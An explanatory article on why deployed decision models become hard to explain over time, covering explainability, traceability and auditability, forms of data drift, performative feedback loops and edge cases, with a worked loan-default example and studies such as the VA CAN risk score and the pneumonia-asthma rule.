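# Why deployed AI systems become hard to explain over time: drift, edge cases and lost traceability

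## What it means to explain a machine's decision

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can work well when an organisation introduces it and, months or years later, make decisions that nobody there can explain. A bank, for example, may be unable to say why its software turned down a loan last winter. People who complain of this may be facing one or more of three problems. The system may have become worse at its task, its decisions may have become harder for people to understand, or the organisation may have lost the evidence it needs to explain a past decision, such as the input data and the version of the software that was running. Each problem can occur without the others. For example, an accurate system may leave no usable records, and a system may still be easy to follow after its accuracy has collapsed.

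### Written rules and learned models

A conventional program follows rules that a person wrote. If a lender's programmer writes a rule to refuse anyone with more than two missed payments, a reader of the code can find it, and somebody at the lender once had a reason for it. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes machine learning as the use of pattern-recognition algorithms on a large set of examples, known as training data, to uncover relationships that might serve as a reliable basis for decisions. The result is a model. In the simplest case, this is a formula, and a fitting procedure sets its numbers, called parameters, to bring the formula's outputs as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. Unlike the lender's rule, these parameters may have no human reason behind them.

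Training data are a sample from a distribution, the overall pattern of which kinds of cases occur, how often, and how they tend to end. Developers usually test a model on other cases from the same distribution. Deployment is the period in which a system makes or informs real decisions. The provider, which builds or supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people or things, may be different companies. The cases that arrive in deployment may not follow the distribution of the training data, or may stop following it over time.

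Take an invented lender that wants to predict default, meaning failure to repay. From its past loans it fits this model:

log-odds of default = −3 + 2 × (debt-to-income ratio) + 1 × (missed payments)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. The probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), so log-odds of zero mean a risk of 50%. The lender refuses every application with a risk above 30%. People at the lender chose that cut-off, unlike the numbers in the formula.

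In January a woman with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.6 and one missed payment applies to a lender. Her log-odds are −3 + 1.2 + 1 = −0.8, a risk of 31%. The lender refuses her, and in October she asks why.

### What she might be asking

Someone who has been refused may want to know why her particular file led to that decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation in this sense as a description, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker took certain inputs and reached a certain conclusion. The paper distinguishes this from explaining a process in general, as one might explain gravity without reference to any falling object. An explanation in the paper's sense should let an observer tell how far a given input influenced the result, for instance by listing the main factors or by showing whether changing one of them would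 have changed the decision.

The January formula supports two kinds of explanation. An attribution is an account of how much each input contributed to the output. Her debt ratio added 1.2 to the log-odds, and her missed payment added 1. A counterfactual explanation is an account of what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Her risk would have been 14% without the missed payment, or just under 30% with the missed payment and a debt ratio of 0.57. She would have received the loan in either case.

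Even so, the formula does not single out one factor as *the* reason. Selbst and Barocas retell a hypothetical that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor devised around 1980, in which a credit-scoring system adds up points for eight features. An applicant who falls one point short could see all eight listed as principal reasons, because a gain on any of them would have changed the outcome. Similarly, the woman in the example missed the cut-off by about one percentage point, and either a slightly lower ratio or a clean payment record would have been enough.

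Suppose instead she wants to know why the lender uses this formula, and why one missed payment weighs as much as half a point of debt ratio. The formula came from the loans in the training data and a series of choices by the developers. Selbst and Barocas list many of these choices, including which outcome to predict, what data to collect, how to label examples, which features to include, how to treat outliers, and how much to tune the model. They note that a lender seeking to maximise profit might predict the expected profit from each applicant, while a more cautious one might predict default. None of this is visible in the three numbers, so someone with only the formula could apply it without learning where it came from.

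Her question may also be a complaint about whether it was right to refuse her. A lender can apply a formula correctly even when it should not be using that formula. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) gives the case of a credit model that picks up a correlation between the quality of borrowers' clothes and their income, and hence their creditworthiness. Even if the correlation is strong, nice clothes do not create creditworthiness, and Kroll's view is that critical evaluation should reject such a model before anyone uses it. Judging a decision requires a standard, which a description of the calculation does not supply. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) makes this point about software releases. It distinguishes provenance, which concerns where a thing came from, and traceability, which concerns how things relate, from justifiability, which concerns whether the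 evidence available at the time supported taking the step. Only a check of justifiability can show that the step should not have been taken.

For this reason, Selbst and Barocas have reservations about explanations whose main use is to help people get a better result next time. Telling the woman to bring her ratio down to 0.57 is useful to her, but it leaves the lender's rules unchallenged and, in their view, shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the people who designed the system to the people it affects.

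Finally, the woman may have a neighbour, also with a debt ratio of 0.6 and one missed payment, who gets a loan in October. She now wants to know why the lender treats a similar applicant differently. The January formula gives the neighbour a risk of 31% and a refusal, so something outside it must have changed. The lender may have retrained the model, moved the cut-off or begun to calculate the debt ratio in another way, or a loan officer may have overruled the software. The formula does not show which of these happened. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports an experiment on credit data in which a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to carry it across the lending threshold. An auditor with only the refreshed model could not reproduce the earlier refusal, and the new model's explanation did not account for it.

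Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat consistency between cases as something people may reasonably want explained in its own right. A bank may properly let income decide a loan, they write, but if it gives income different weight in apparently similar cases, it becomes hard to predict and hard to trust. They add that explanations take time and effort, so society tends to demand one only when the decision affects somebody else, there is some value in knowing whether it was an error, and there is reason to suspect that it was. Their grounds for suspicion include different results for two apparently identical people. When the woman was refused in January, she perhaps had no particular reason to doubt the decision. The neighbour's loan gives her one nine months later, and the lender then needs a record of both decisions to answer her.

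### Kinds of opacity

The lender's formula is unusually easy to read. Most complaints about unexplained decisions concern systems that are opaque in some way, and the sources of opacity differ. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, looked at mechanisms that classify and rank, such as spam filters, card-fraud detection and credit scoring, and distinguished three forms:

- opacity as intentional secrecy by a company or a state;
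- opacity as technical illiteracy, where people lack the training to read what is in front of them;
- opacity that arises from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate.

The hypothetical lender could make its formula opaque through secrecy by declaring it a trade secret. The formula is already opaque to any applicant who doesn't know what a logarithm is. It would become opaque through complexity if the lender replaced its two inputs with several thousand that interact. Disclosure helps with secrecy, and an expert adviser helps applicants who lack the technical knowledge, but even an expert with full access to a very large model may be unable to follow it.

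Selbst and Barocas adapt Burrell's scheme and argue that secrecy and the need for expertise are old problems, common to many kinds of decision-making. They argue that learned models differ because they can be inscrutable and nonintuitive. A model is inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". A model is easier to follow if its output changes at a steady rate as an input changes (linearity), if the output always moves in the same direction (monotonicity), if it makes no sudden jumps (continuity), and if there are few inputs (low dimensionality). Their test is simulatability, computer scientist Zachary Lipton's term for whether a person can run the model in their head, and the lender's formula meets it if the person may use a pencil.

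A model is nonintuitive when people can see which relationship it relies on but cannot sensibly explain why that relationship holds. One example is a finding that employees who install a web browser other than the one their computer came with stay longer in their jobs. A hiring rule based on that finding would have a single variable and be simple to disclose, but a rejected candidate would still be baffled about why their browser mattered.

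Complexity and nonintuitiveness can be hard to separate in practice. Selbst and Barocas quote a real scoring table from Taylor's time that gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for six months to a year and five months, and 27 points for a year and a half to three years and five months. Applicants could not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. The article presents this as an example of complexity, but it is at least as good an example of nonintuitiveness. Anyone can look up the points, but it is hard to see why a person who has just moved in should be a better risk than one who has stayed three years.

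The remedies differ as well. Addressing inscrutability requires a usable description of the rules, while addressing nonintuitiveness requires an account of why the rules are what they are, which depends on the data and the developers' choices. People often skip this step and rely on intuition instead. Selbst and Barocas are wary of that, and give an example from their own experience. Researchers had found that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. When Selbst and Barocas wrote about this finding, they disagreed over which animal had been standing in the snow until they checked the source, and either version would have convinced them equally well.

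Kroll objects to the idea that some systems are beyond understanding. Whoever decided that a system was fit for its purpose must have had reasons, and outsiders can examine those reasons even if no one can follow the mechanism. They can study what the system's makers wanted it to do and what trade-offs they accepted, or they can study its inputs, outputs and consequences. If a company cannot say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, Kroll sees that as a design choice the company made because the system was profitable anyway. Kroll considers it malpractice to deploy technology without adequate understanding.

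This argument is persuasive about whether a system is justified, but less useful to the woman who wants to know why she was refused. Kroll accepts this limit, arguing that an individual right to explanation is the wrong remedy because it does not address effects on whole groups. The argument also becomes harder to sustain over time, because the lender's reasons for thinking its model adequate date from the launch and concern the applicants of that period. Kroll does ask operators to consider how a deployed system changes the world around it and whether those changes undermine their original assumptions. If an operator never does so, its reasons may no longer apply by October.

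### Four properties that come apart

The vocabulary in this field is unsettled, and specialists confuse its terms. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) is a chapter that criticizes inconsistent terminology. Yet it defines explainability in words that a note added after publication traces to a definition of *interpretability*. It also departs from Lipton's use of the two words, which it calls an oversight.

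Explainability here means that people can get an accurate account of why a system produced an output. This accuracy is usually called fidelity. Han requires a faithful link from the final action back to the inputs and rules actually used, and rejects plausible stories composed afterwards.

Reproducibility is a narrower property, meaning that the same system run again on the same input gives the same output. Han, who asks for a reconstruction of the whole process and not just its result, describes how a bank could have a faithful explanation without reproducibility, or the reverse. The bank might be able to explain faithfully why a mortgage was refused, yet lack the historical system state needed to reconstruct the decision. Or it might perfectly rerun the work of several AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks by calling other software) as they sort money-laundering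 alerts, and still not establish why they escalated a given case.

Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back to the inputs, versions, rules and people that produced it. Definitions vary in scope. The software engineering standard that Azarang quotes defines it only as the degree to which one can establish relationships between such things as requirements, system elements and tests. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, want to link a system's behaviour at a given time to design choices, data and responsible parties. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) goes further and includes the purpose for which people created the system.

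On any of these readings, a decision can be traceable but unexplained, or the reverse. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a large neural network and logs everything. In October its staff can name the version that scored an application and the manager who released it, but they cannot explain why the risk came out at 31%. With the original formula, they can recompute the woman's 31% and explain it to her in a minute, even if they have lost all record of who set the cut-off and which past loans went into the model.

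Auditability means that an authorised outsider can check, from evidence, what a system did and whether it was allowed. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) stresses that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable. An examiner could run the lender's neural network on a set of test files, compare the results with the lending policy and inspect the logs, all without an explanation for any single refusal. A lender with a simple formula and complete files is not auditable if it lets no outsider see them. However, the paper also counts the lack of explainability among the main technical barriers to an audit. Han points out that a decision can be fully substantiated and still biased, or unbiased with nothing to substantiate it.

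All four properties can change while a system is in use. *TRACE* (2026) distinguishes generating an explanation, which concerns one prediction at one moment, from governing explanation, which concerns whether an organisation can keep explaining all its decisions over time. The paper promotes its own measuring framework and so may overstate the gap between the two, but the lender example supports the distinction. Explaining the refusal in January took one line of arithmetic, but explaining it in October also requires the woman's file as it stood in January and the formula and cut-off used then.

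Knowledge held by people can also be lost. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) uses "comprehensibility" to mean whether anyone still understands what a whole system does, particularly as AI-written components accumulate. One participant in that research described hidden bugs in large codebases, where AI produces code faster than people can understand it. The paper scores comprehensibility and traceability together, on the grounds that both depend on the same organisational competence. Arguably they should be scored separately, because a company can still have a complete log of decisions and changes after every employee who knew how to read it has left.

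## Drift: the world changes and the model does not

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in how those data relate to the right answer, while the model stays the same. Suppose the lender files every application and changes nothing after January, including its formula, its 30% cut-off and how it calculates the debt ratio. Its decisions can still get worse, because its applicants or the economy may change.

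Lenders are exposed to drift because they tend not to update their models often. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) describes the usual practice as building a model of loan default on a fixed window of past loans and then using it for a long time with little change. In the paper's tests, three such models all ranked borrowers somewhat less well on loans from later periods.

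### Three kinds of drift

Write X for the inputs, here the debt ratio and the missed payments, and Y for the outcome, default or repayment. P(X) describes how often each kind of application arrives, and P(Y) how common default is overall. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, is how often applicants of a given kind default. The lender's formula is an attempt to estimate it. The probability of meeting a certain kind of applicant with a certain outcome splits up in two ways:

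P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y)

Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, use this identity to classify drift by the part that changes:

- covariate shift, in which P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same;
- label shift, in which P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same;
- concept drift, in which P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same.

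The lender would face covariate shift if it began advertising to recent graduates and applicants with heavy debts became twice as common. As long as people with the same debts and payment record repay as often as before, the formula remains equally accurate for each of them, and the lender just refuses more people. Problems arise if the formula was only roughly right for heavily indebted people and the lender had seen too few of them to notice. Some of the graduates may even have higher debt ratios than anyone in the training data, so there would be no earlier default rate to compare theirs with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in P(Y|X) is ill-defined where old and new inputs do not overlap.

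A recession that doubles the default rate from 10% to 20% might bring label shift. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) gives the strict condition that the mix of features within each outcome group must not change, so new defaulters must look like earlier defaulters, and new repayers like earlier repayers. The overall odds of default rise from one default for every nine repayments to one for every four, a factor of 2.25. By Bayes' rule, the same factor multiplies every applicant's odds, which adds ln 2.25, or 0.81, to their log-odds. The woman with a debt ratio of 0.6 and one missed payment moves from −0.8 to about zero, so her risk is now 50%, but the lender's formula still gives 31%. The formula's two weights are correct, but its constant should be −2.19 instead of −3.

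As an example of concept drift, suppose interest rates rise and existing debts become harder to carry, so the weight on the debt ratio should be 3 instead of 2. The woman's risk is now 45%. A man with a debt ratio of 0.1 and two missed payments also had a risk of 31% in January, but his has risen only to 33%. The lender's formula still gives them both the same risk, and changing its constant would not make their estimates differ.

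These categories overlap. In the recession the woman's own risk changed, so label shift alters P(Y|X) too. Unlike the change in the interest-rate example, it moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Several kinds of drift can also happen at once, and authors use the terms differently. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (Komnick, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) follows a common usage in which "concept drift" covers any change in the data's distribution over time. A reader who meets the term in an engineering paper therefore cannot assume that the relation between inputs and answers has changed.

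Changes in record-keeping can shift a model's data even if the patients do not change. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro (2025) examined models that predict deaths in hospital, using the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. During those years the hospital moved from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which had 13,000 codes, to the tenth, which has about 68,000. Fernández-Narro grouped both sets of codes into common chapters to reduce the effect, but the changeover still split the data into two distinct periods and coincided with a loss of performance.

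### What the usual measures pick up

Suppose the lender tests the formula by lending to 1,000 applicants regardless of its result and recording which ones the formula would have refused. It would have refused 200. Of the 1,000 borrowers, 100 default, including 60 of those 200.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flagged, here 60 out of 100. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. The two are connected through prevalence, which is how common the outcome is:

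PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / share flagged

In the test, PPV is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.3, or 30%. If only 5% of applicants defaulted, and the formula still flagged 200 people and caught 60% of the defaulters, PPV would fall to 15%, and each refusal would be half as likely to be warranted.

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and how often the event happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 31% of the applicants it gives a 31% risk of default will default. Discrimination is the ability to rank people who have the outcome above those who do not, usually measured by AUROC, or AUC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, an error that lowers everyone's predicted log-odds by 0.81 does not change it.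 The lender in the recession could therefore report the same AUROC as before while half of the applicants given a 31% risk defaulted.

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three types of model on loans made in 2013 through the US company LendingClub and tested them on its 2016 loans. The recorded default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. AUROC was weak from the start, at 0.61 to 0.65, and did not fall, but the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 7 to 8 percentage points. Adding the same constant to every borrower's predicted log-odds removed between 64% and 93% of that gap. The lender could not have made this correction in time, because calculating the constant required the 2016 outcomes.

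It looks like label shift, but Shoeibi and colleagues rightly decline to name a cause, because their data include only loans that had already ended in repayment or default. The data could omit a 2016 loan still being repaid but include one that had quickly defaulted, which would raise the default rate even if borrowers had not changed. They also added artificial changes to the relation between inputs and outcomes to see whether their tests would detect them. Only the largest produced a clear response, and only with one type of model, so the tests may have missed milder concept drift.

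### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) gives its primary care patients a Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which ranks them from 0 to 99 by their predicted chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied version 2.5 of the score, a logistic regression like the lender's but with many more inputs. Its developers fitted it to records from 2016, and the VA began using it in January 2019.

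The researchers used the original coefficients to recalculate every enrolled veteran's score for each December from 2016 to 2020, then checked what had happened to each person by the following March. This produced 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million people. Because the coefficients were fixed, a change in performance could not come from a change to the formula.

Several VA offices treat a score of 90 or more as high risk. At that cut-off, the study found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018 on any of its six measures. By 2020, PPV had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate, the share of veterans without the outcome whom the score flagged, had risen from 8.5% to 8.8%. Across more than five million people, that increase means an estimated 18,288 additional false positives. AUC remained stable, but calibration worsened, and the predictions became inaccurate in the highest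 risk groups, where doctors are most likely to act on them.

The decline also affected a figure that the VA uses to judge its own care, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. This share was nearly the same in 2018 (2.9%) and 2020 (2.8%), but the group of veterans it described had changed. Among flagged veterans who had a visit, the share who were false positives rose from 61% to 69%.

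The table below shows the fall in PPV in more detail. All figures are percentages. The first four columns are the study's published rates, as shares of all veterans. The PPV column is calculated from those rounded rates, so it can differ from the published values by a tenth of a point.

| December score | Had the outcome | Flagged, had the outcome | Flagged, did not | Not flagged, had the outcome | PPV |
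|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76 | 1.82 | 8.17 | 1.94 | 18.2 |
| 2017 | 3.88 | 1.87 | 8.13 | 2.01 | 18.7 |
| 2018 | 3.89 | 1.84 | 8.15 | 2.04 | 18.4 |
| 2019 | 3.13 | 1.57 | 8.42 | 1.56 | 15.7 |
| 2020 | 2.97 | 1.42 | 8.57 | 1.54 | 14.2 |

Because the CAN score is a ranking, a cut-off of 90 always flags about a tenth of veterans, 9.99% in both 2016 and 2020. In 2016 the score flagged 1.82 of the 3.76 percent who had the outcome, a sensitivity of 48.4%. The next step is this reference's own calculation, not the study's. It holds those two figures constant and changes only the prevalence:

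2016: 48.4% × 3.76% / 9.99% = 18.2%

2020: 48.4% × 2.97% / 9.99% = 14.4%

The fall in prevalence alone therefore accounts for nearly all of the decline. The score was about as good as before at finding the veterans who would go into hospital or die, but there were fewer of them. Because the list stayed the same length, more of its places went to veterans who had neither outcome.

This arithmetic doesn't explain why the outcome became rarer. Kolla and colleagues point mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, which kept people away from hospitals. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because the largest change, 2.7 of the 4 points, came between the scores of December 2018 and December 2019. The 90-day follow-up for the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had only just begun to disrupt American hospitals. The study compares 2016 with 2018, 2019 with 2020, and 2016 with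 2020, so it never examines the change from 2018 to 2019 by itself.

Shifts in the inputs do not explain the drift either. The researchers identified 19 inputs whose distribution had shifted markedly, including outpatient visits, telehealth use, hospital stays and some laboratory results. When they refitted the model to the 2016 records without these inputs, all together or one category at a time, the drift was no smaller on any measure. The paper's summary still calls variables of these kinds significant contributors to drift, which this test does not support.

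The formula's mean predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, while the actual rate of hospitalization or death fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If the shift in recorded inputs had caused this fall, the formula should have predicted lower risk, because it uses those inputs. Veterans with the same recorded characteristics had probably become less likely to go into hospital or die. That would be a change in P(Y|X), but these overall figures are not enough to tell whether it was uniform, in the way label shift produces, or more uneven. The study lists among its limitations that it did not measure changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

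All of this happened to a formula that anyone can read. The study's supplement lists the coefficients, so a clerk with a veteran's record could work out why the score came to 93. That explanation would be as correct in 2020 as in 2016, but it would not show that high scores had come to mean less. The reason was a change in how often veterans were going into hospital or dying, and the formula contains no information about that. The system got worse even though its individual scores remained just as easy to explain.

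Recalibration, the simplest repair, would not have helped either. It adjusts the predicted probabilities but usually keeps people in the same order, and the CAN score flags people by rank, so the same veterans would have been on the list.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Drift can also come from the model's own use, which can change the data it later receives. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this performativity and note that in practice it tends to look like ordinary drift. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it.

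*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes a model whose lower risk predictions lead a lender to offer more low-interest loans. Some borrowers who used to look risky can now afford to repay. The lender's records then show a changed relation between features and repayment, which an analyst could easily attribute to the economy instead of the model.

Retraining does not necessarily get rid of the problem. In the notation of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once that model is in use. Each retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average error on the data that the previous model helped to produce:

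θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₖ))

The process settles down if the data do not respond too strongly to the model, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change, γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around its minimum, and β measures how much the slope of the error depends on the data. If εβ/γ is one half, each retraining at least halves the remaining distance to a stable point, where retraining on new data no longer changes the model. A different model might still do better on the data it would itself produce, but the lender has no such data and would see nothing wrong.

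A further difficulty for lenders is that they learn whether people repay only if they lend to them. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, point out that a lender's later data therefore come from the applicants its earlier models rated safest, and that testing a new model on those people overestimates how well it will do. The lender with the 30% cut-off will never find out whether the woman it refused in January would have repaid. If loan officers also overrule the formula without recording why, the gap in the data is even harder to correct. Kozodoi and colleagues checked their methods against a group of loans that a lender had approved at random, which few lenders are willing to pay for. They found that guessing the missing outcomes improved the models only modestly.

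In medicine, a useful prediction can make a model look inaccurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of septic shock. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Conversely, if doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, and the patients do badly for lack of it, the model appears accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines such cases, in which a model does harm without any loss of measured performance, and finds that a drop in discrimination after deployment may even be a sign of benefit. A fall in AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how people acted on the predictions.

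It is unclear how common this is. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says it occurs whenever a prediction concerns people, but that is too broad, because a prediction that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing. It could happen in ordinary public services. In Scotland, general practitioners could already see the third version of SPARRA, a score for the risk of emergency admission, when its developers were preparing the fourth. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that doctors may have been acting on the old scores, which would affect the data used for the new ones.

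Kolla and colleagues do not test whether feedback explains the CAN result, but their figures are evidence against it. Outcomes fell in the first year that the VA used version 2.5, which is consistent with feedback. But if staff had been keeping flagged veterans out of hospital, the improvement should have been concentrated among those veterans. Between the scores of December 2018 and December 2019, outcomes fell by about 15% in the flagged group and by about 24% among everyone else.

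### How steady is the decline?

People often talk about models "decaying", as though their performance declined at a regular rate. Much of the support for this comes from one early study, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which states that temporal degradation occurred in 91% of cases. People often repeat this as a finding that 91% of AI models degrade.

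Vela and colleagues paired each of four standard types of model with each of 32 datasets, which made 128 cases, and simulated 20,000 deployments. In each deployment, they trained a model on a year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from a later date. They then divided the model's later error by its error at launch, so a result of 2 meant the error had doubled. All the models had predicted well at first.

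The 91% is the share of those 128 pairs that showed degradation, but the paper gives no cut-off for how much worse a model had to become to count. Elsewhere it treats a model as accurate while its error is less than double the original, but it does not connect that test to the 91%. The figure is also not an estimate for AI systems in general, because of the data used. Fifteen of the 32 datasets concern flight delays at US airports, eleven concern share prices, and the rest concern hospital waiting times and the weather. All of them involve predicting a quantity, such as a delay in minutes, rather than making a yes-or-no judgement about a person, such as whether a borrower will default.

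The patterns in the study are more useful than the percentage. Some models got gradually worse, and some worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In others, the typical error hardly changed but individual errors varied much more. A few models stayed accurate for years. On the same weather data, a neural network broke down after about a year while a penalised linear regression remained reliable.

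Vela and colleagues go too far when they conclude from this that ageing is separate from drift, because a fixed model's expected error can change only if the data change. They chose datasets without abrupt jumps in the quantity to be predicted, but that does not rule out slower changes, or changes in how the inputs relate to that quantity. They do show that the same drift can ruin one model and barely affect another.

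Later work by Lee and colleagues supports this. They tested models that predict whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly on an online learning platform, using data from five school years between 2019 and 2024. All the models lost AUC as they aged, but by very different amounts. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, an older method whose parameters teachers can interpret directly, lost about 0.03 over four years and seemed to level off at 0.82. The most accurate model initially was a neural network with an attention mechanism, which lets it draw on any earlier point in a pupil's history. It started at about 0.92 and lost about 0.17, ending with a lower AUC than the more interpretable method. Lee and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism, since another neural network without one held up better, but they did not isolate its effect and cannot say what had changed about the pupils.

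The evidence from lending is mixed, even for a single company. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, trained a model on LendingClub loans from before 2010 and applied it unchanged to loans from 2010 to 2018. Its ranking of borrowers gradually worsened after 2012, and its mean AUC was 0.608, compared with 0.661 for a model retrained every year. The paper is carelessly drafted and gives inconsistent values for the same thresholds. The unchanged model was also trained only on loans made around the 2008 financial crisis, so the gap may reflect unusual training data as much as the model's age. Shoeibi and colleagues found no decline in ranking performance between 2013 and 2016 on loans from the same company.

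*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) followed a model for 11 years that had been trained on 2008 LendingClub loans. Changes in its inputs and scores accumulated well beyond the paper's alarm level, while a fraud dataset put through the same checks barely changed. The checks do not measure errors, so they show that the borrowers changed but do not show that the model failed. Some declines in performance look regular. In the fraud-detection experiment in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), performance fell in each successive period.

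The CAN score held up for two years, and then most of its decline came in a single year. A specific event, the change of coding system, also affected the Boston hospital's models. Time since training is therefore a poor guide to how far a model can be trusted. An organisation that reviews its model on a fixed schedule may find no problems in several reviews and then, a few months after the last one, be relying on scores whose meaning has changed.

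An average can also hide changes in particular groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for "fairness drift", a change over time in the gap between how well a model works for different groups. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, then tracked their performance through 2023, using 1.74 million VA operations in all. Some gaps stayed the same, and others widened or narrowed. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but its accuracy fell more for Black patients. Updating it improved the results for both groups without closing the gap. The gap in its calibration between men and women narrowed because the predictions for men had deteriorated, and it returned when an update corrected them. The updates aimed at good calibration across all patients, 91% of whom were men.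 *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers a method for finding the groups for which a model's performance declines most, so that repairs can be directed at them.

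## Edge cases: outputs that fit the training data but not the situation

A system can also fail when nothing has drifted. An edge case is a situation that is rare or absent in the training data, so the pattern the model learned may not fit it. It can occur on the first day of deployment or five years later, and the system's output may still look normal.

Suppose a nurse applies to the lender after returning from six months of unpaid leave to her usual salary. The lender divides her debts by her income over the past year, which was half that salary, so her debt ratio is 1.2 instead of 0.6. She has no missed payments. The formula gives log-odds of −3 + 2.4 = −0.6, a risk of 35%, and the lender refuses her. With her usual salary as the income, her risk would be 14%. Most people in the training data with a ratio of 1.2 had heavy debts for their normal income, and the formula has no input that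 distinguishes her from them.

Other failures can look similar from outside. If a programmer had mistakenly divided debts by monthly income, the software would have a bug and every applicant's ratio would be wrong. If an applicant worked out the formula and moved debts into a relative's name to get under the cut-off, that would be an attack, in which somebody constructs an input to get a particular output. If the lender had trained its model to predict late payment when it cared about default, the objective would be badly chosen and the model would penalize people who pay a few days late. In the nurse's case, the arithmetic was right, the application was honest and the objective was reasonable. These categories can overlap, because attackers can look for edge cases to exploit and some bugs appear only in rare situations.

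### What "technically correct" can mean

People often describe a result like the nurse's as technically correct but wrong in context. Whether it is correct depends on the standard, and people use at least three:

- the training data, if the output matches what happened in similar past cases;
- the stated objective, if the system does well on the quantity its developers chose to optimise;
- the letter of a rule, if the output follows an instruction as somebody wrote it.

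The nurse's refusal meets all of them. About 35% of past borrowers with her two numbers defaulted. The formula may have the lowest average error of any formula with those inputs, even though it is wrong about her. The lender's rule is to refuse anyone above 30%. But the lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and she probably would. The 35% is a good estimate for people with her two numbers in general, but the lender needed an estimate for a nurse who had just gone back to work.

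### The asthma rule

The best-known example is a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

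The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule was obviously odd, but it took the project's doctors to explain it, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

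Some invented numbers show what went wrong. Say that 11% of all pneumonia patients die. Everyone with asthma goes to intensive care, and 5% of them die, but 25% would have died at home. A model trained on these records estimates the first of these quantities, while the hospital needs the second:

P(death | asthma, treated as in the past) = 5%

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 25%

More records of the same kind would not help, because asthma was common enough in the data but none of the records describes an asthmatic patient who went home. An ordinary test would not help either. The patients in the test set received the same intensive care, so a model that predicted 5% would score better than one that predicted 25%. Hospitals that followed the model's predictions would have sent asthmatic patients home without intensive care, creating the situation that was missing from the data.

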